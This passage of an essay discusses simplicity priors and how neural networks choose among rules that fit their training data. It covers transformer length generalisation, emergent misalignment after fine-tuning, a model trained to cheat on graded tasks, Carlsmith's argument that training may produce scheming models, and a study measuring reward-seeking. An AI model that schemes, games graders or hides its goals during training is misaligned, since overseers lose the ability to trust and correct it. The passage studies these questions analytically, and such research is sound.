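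A language without loops is not universal, so the invariance theorem doesn't limit how much longer a rule can be in it than in a universal one. The DNF formula for parity grows from 448 conditions at seven bits to about 10.5 million at 20 bits, while the ordinary program stays the same length. A transformer's weights instead have to be set more precisely as strings get longer, which should raise C in Bushnaq's bound. If a transformer can write out intermediate steps, it can loop and in principle simulate any Turing machine. The invariance theorem then becomes relevant again, although the constant could be large.

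The idea of an effective reference machine could explain nothing if researchers chose the language after seeing the results. Sterkenburg's objection that every computable method approximates some universal prior applies here. Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L when researchers already knew that transformers struggled with parity and addition, and they admit that some of its restrictions may seem contrived. The experiments that reversed the digits or changed the intermediate steps are better evidence, because RASP-L predicted the effects of those changes.

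Altabaa and colleagues ran a broader test of C-RASP and six other theories. In their length experiments, networks trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 had to succeed on inputs up to size 256. C-RASP was right about 13 of the 16 tasks, more than any other theory. Always predicting failure would have been right about 10. On learning at a fixed size, C-RASP was right about 16 of 19 tasks, compared with 11 for always predicting failure.

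One of C-RASP's wrong predictions concerned a task in which the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies what came next. C-RASP can count symbols but can't look them up by content, so it predicted that transformers would fail, but they succeeded. RASP-L does include this lookup. C-RASP correctly predicted that parity is hard, and its explanation is that no transformer of the relevant kind can express parity. Altabaa and colleagues think this explanation is wrong, because the evidence points to a failure of optimisation.

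The results also depended on details that these languages leave out. Networks learned different tasks depending on how they encoded symbol positions, and no encoding worked for every task. On strings of brackets with unlimited nesting, only one of 27 configurations succeeded, in one run out of five. Large language models answering without reasoning failed on the majority task at large sizes, although small transformers trained only on that task learned it. A language modelled on the architecture can therefore predict which kinds of rule a network is likely to learn, but a trained model's effective reference machine also depends on its data and training.

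Even with the right language, predictions about a particular dataset may be infeasible. Zhou and colleagues suspect that finding the shortest RASP-L program for given data is intractable, for reasons similar to those that make Kolmogorov complexity uncomputable. They also can't predict how far beyond the training lengths a network will succeed.

### Broad and narrow lessons from fine-tuning

For a large language model, the effective reference machine includes everything the model has already learned. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a small set of examples, shows how this earlier learning affects its choice among fitting rules. Betley, Evans and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The examples fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad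 one, "behave badly in general", and the models moved some way towards the broad one. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes another case, in which a model that learned 19th-century names for birds also expressed 19th-century views about women.

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task. If so, the broad rule is in effect simpler for a model that already has a general concept of bad behaviour. To compare the two rules using Bushnaq's bound, we would need to know what share of weight space each solution fills. A solution would usually fill a larger share if it required a smaller change to the weights or tolerated larger random disturbances.

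Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to the idea that models simply switch to a broad rule. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each question was from the training examples in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training examples. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

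These figures probably make individual answers look more predictable than they are, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and, for each model, reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though they found the same pattern across many layers. Another AI model scored the answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.6 with human scores.

The format of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. A rule such as "give harmful information" would fit both versions equally well, so its simplicity alone can't explain the difference. What the models learned seems to spread from the examples to questions that resemble them, including in format, and the choice is not simply between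 one narrow rule and one broad one.

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case in which bad behaviour spread much less, as *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts. They deliberately trained a version of the company's model Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on other tasks of this kind, but it was no worse than the ordinary version at refusing harmful requests or attempts to make it go rogue. It did things it otherwise refused to do only when a prompt told it that it would receive a grade and the grader was clearly visible in its environment. The rules "cheat on these tasks", "get a high grade whenever there is one" and "behave badly everywhere" all fitted its training, and its behaviour was closest to the rule about grades. Nobody has calculated program lengths that would have predicted both this result and the broader effect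 of insecure code.

### Simplicity and a model's goals

Some researchers apply the same reasoning to the goals of future AI systems. A model schemes if it behaves well during training in order to keep its own goals and gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines an argument that training might produce such a model because its goals could be simpler. It has four premises:

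1. A trained model has a goal that is a distinct part of it, so training could have produced much the same model with a different goal.
2. Many goals lead to equally good behaviour in training. A model with almost any long-term goal, if it understands its situation, has a reason to score well so that training doesn't change that goal.
3. Good behaviour without scheming requires a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer's goal can be nearly anything. Some schemers' goals are therefore probably simpler than the intended one.
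4. Among models that score equally well, training favours the simpler ones.

Carlsmith takes the argument seriously but suspects that the difference in simplicity is small. A capable model already represents many concepts, so a goal may need little more than a pointer to one of them. If there are a million concepts, a plain pointer takes about 20 bits whichever one it selects. Even a small difference would matter under M. Five bits give odds of 32 to 1, as for programs A and B, and good behaviour in training never changes those odds. But a schemer also has to reason about how to protect its goal, which takes time, and under the speed prior, doubling the running time would cancel one bit of its advantage. Carlsmith put the overall probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use the methods of the time to train goal-directed models that understand their situation.

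Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, though they mainly target a related argument that schemers are likely because so many different goals would produce them. By the same reasoning, they point out, neural networks would never generalise, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. The 19¹⁶ functions that fit three observations are an example. Networks do generalise, so counting possible outcomes as if they were equally likely is a poor way to predict what training will produce.

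This objection works against equal weights but is much weaker against the argument from simplicity. A bias towards simple functions is one of the main explanations of why networks generalise, so someone who accepts that explanation already accepts something close to the fourth premise. Belrose and Pope respond to the simplicity argument mainly by attacking the idea that a model has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill in different ways. They think goals are just a way to describe patterns in behaviour. If they are right, it makes little sense to compare the lengths of two goals while holding the rest of the model fixed, and we would have to compare whole models.

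Training could also produce a reward-seeking model, whose goal is to get high scores. During training, it may behave exactly like a model whose goal is to help its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) designed a way to tell the two apart. If a model is taught that its grader prefers a certain style of code and begins to use that style, it might be seeking reward, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore fine-tune the model on synthetic documents in which the grader has one preference and the users or developers have another, and observe which preference it follows. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did.

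This observation of one model trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, doesn't show that reward-seeking became dominant because it was simpler. *Physics of RL* offers another explanation, based on a toy model of reinforcement learning. A habit that works in only one of 100 training environments can earn reward only there, while reasoning about how to get reward can succeed in all 100. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore start with a very low probability and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

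Description length could also favour one general rule over 100 separate habits. If each habit takes 10 bits, 100 of them take 1,000 bits, while a general rule that replaces them all might take 200. But the two explanations differ on how many more environments are needed when the general rule is less probable. If description length decides the outcome, making the rule ten times less probable adds 3.3 bits to its length, which a fixed number of extra environments would offset. In *Physics of RL*, the boundary is roughly a straight line when the rule's probability and the number of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so the number of environments would have to grow by a fixed factor instead. Experiments that varied both quantities could in principle distinguish the two explanations.

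The starting point also matters in reinforcement learning, because a model can earn reward only for behaviour it tries. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which training strengthens already common behaviour the most. Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between two equally rewarded strategies, whereas Bayes' rule leaves the odds between two equally successful hypotheses unchanged.

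The theorems about universal priors come closer to supporting the premise that many goals fit the same training behaviour than to supporting any of the other three premises. They imply that data on which two hypotheses agree can't change the odds between them. But they don't show that a schemer would behave well throughout training, which depends on what the model understands and how it reasons.

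The theorems don't bear on whether a model has a separate goal. They also don't establish that schemers' goals are simpler. Changing the reference machine can reverse a difference of a few bits, and the relevant machine here would be a pretrained model, for which nobody has measured the code lengths of goals. The theorems don't imply that training favours simple models either, because dominance and regret bounds compare the losses of predictors, and two models that behave identically in training have the same loss there. Evidence that training favours one of them has to come from studying trained networks, and networks failed to learn the rules for parity and repeated symbols, even though those rules have very short programs.
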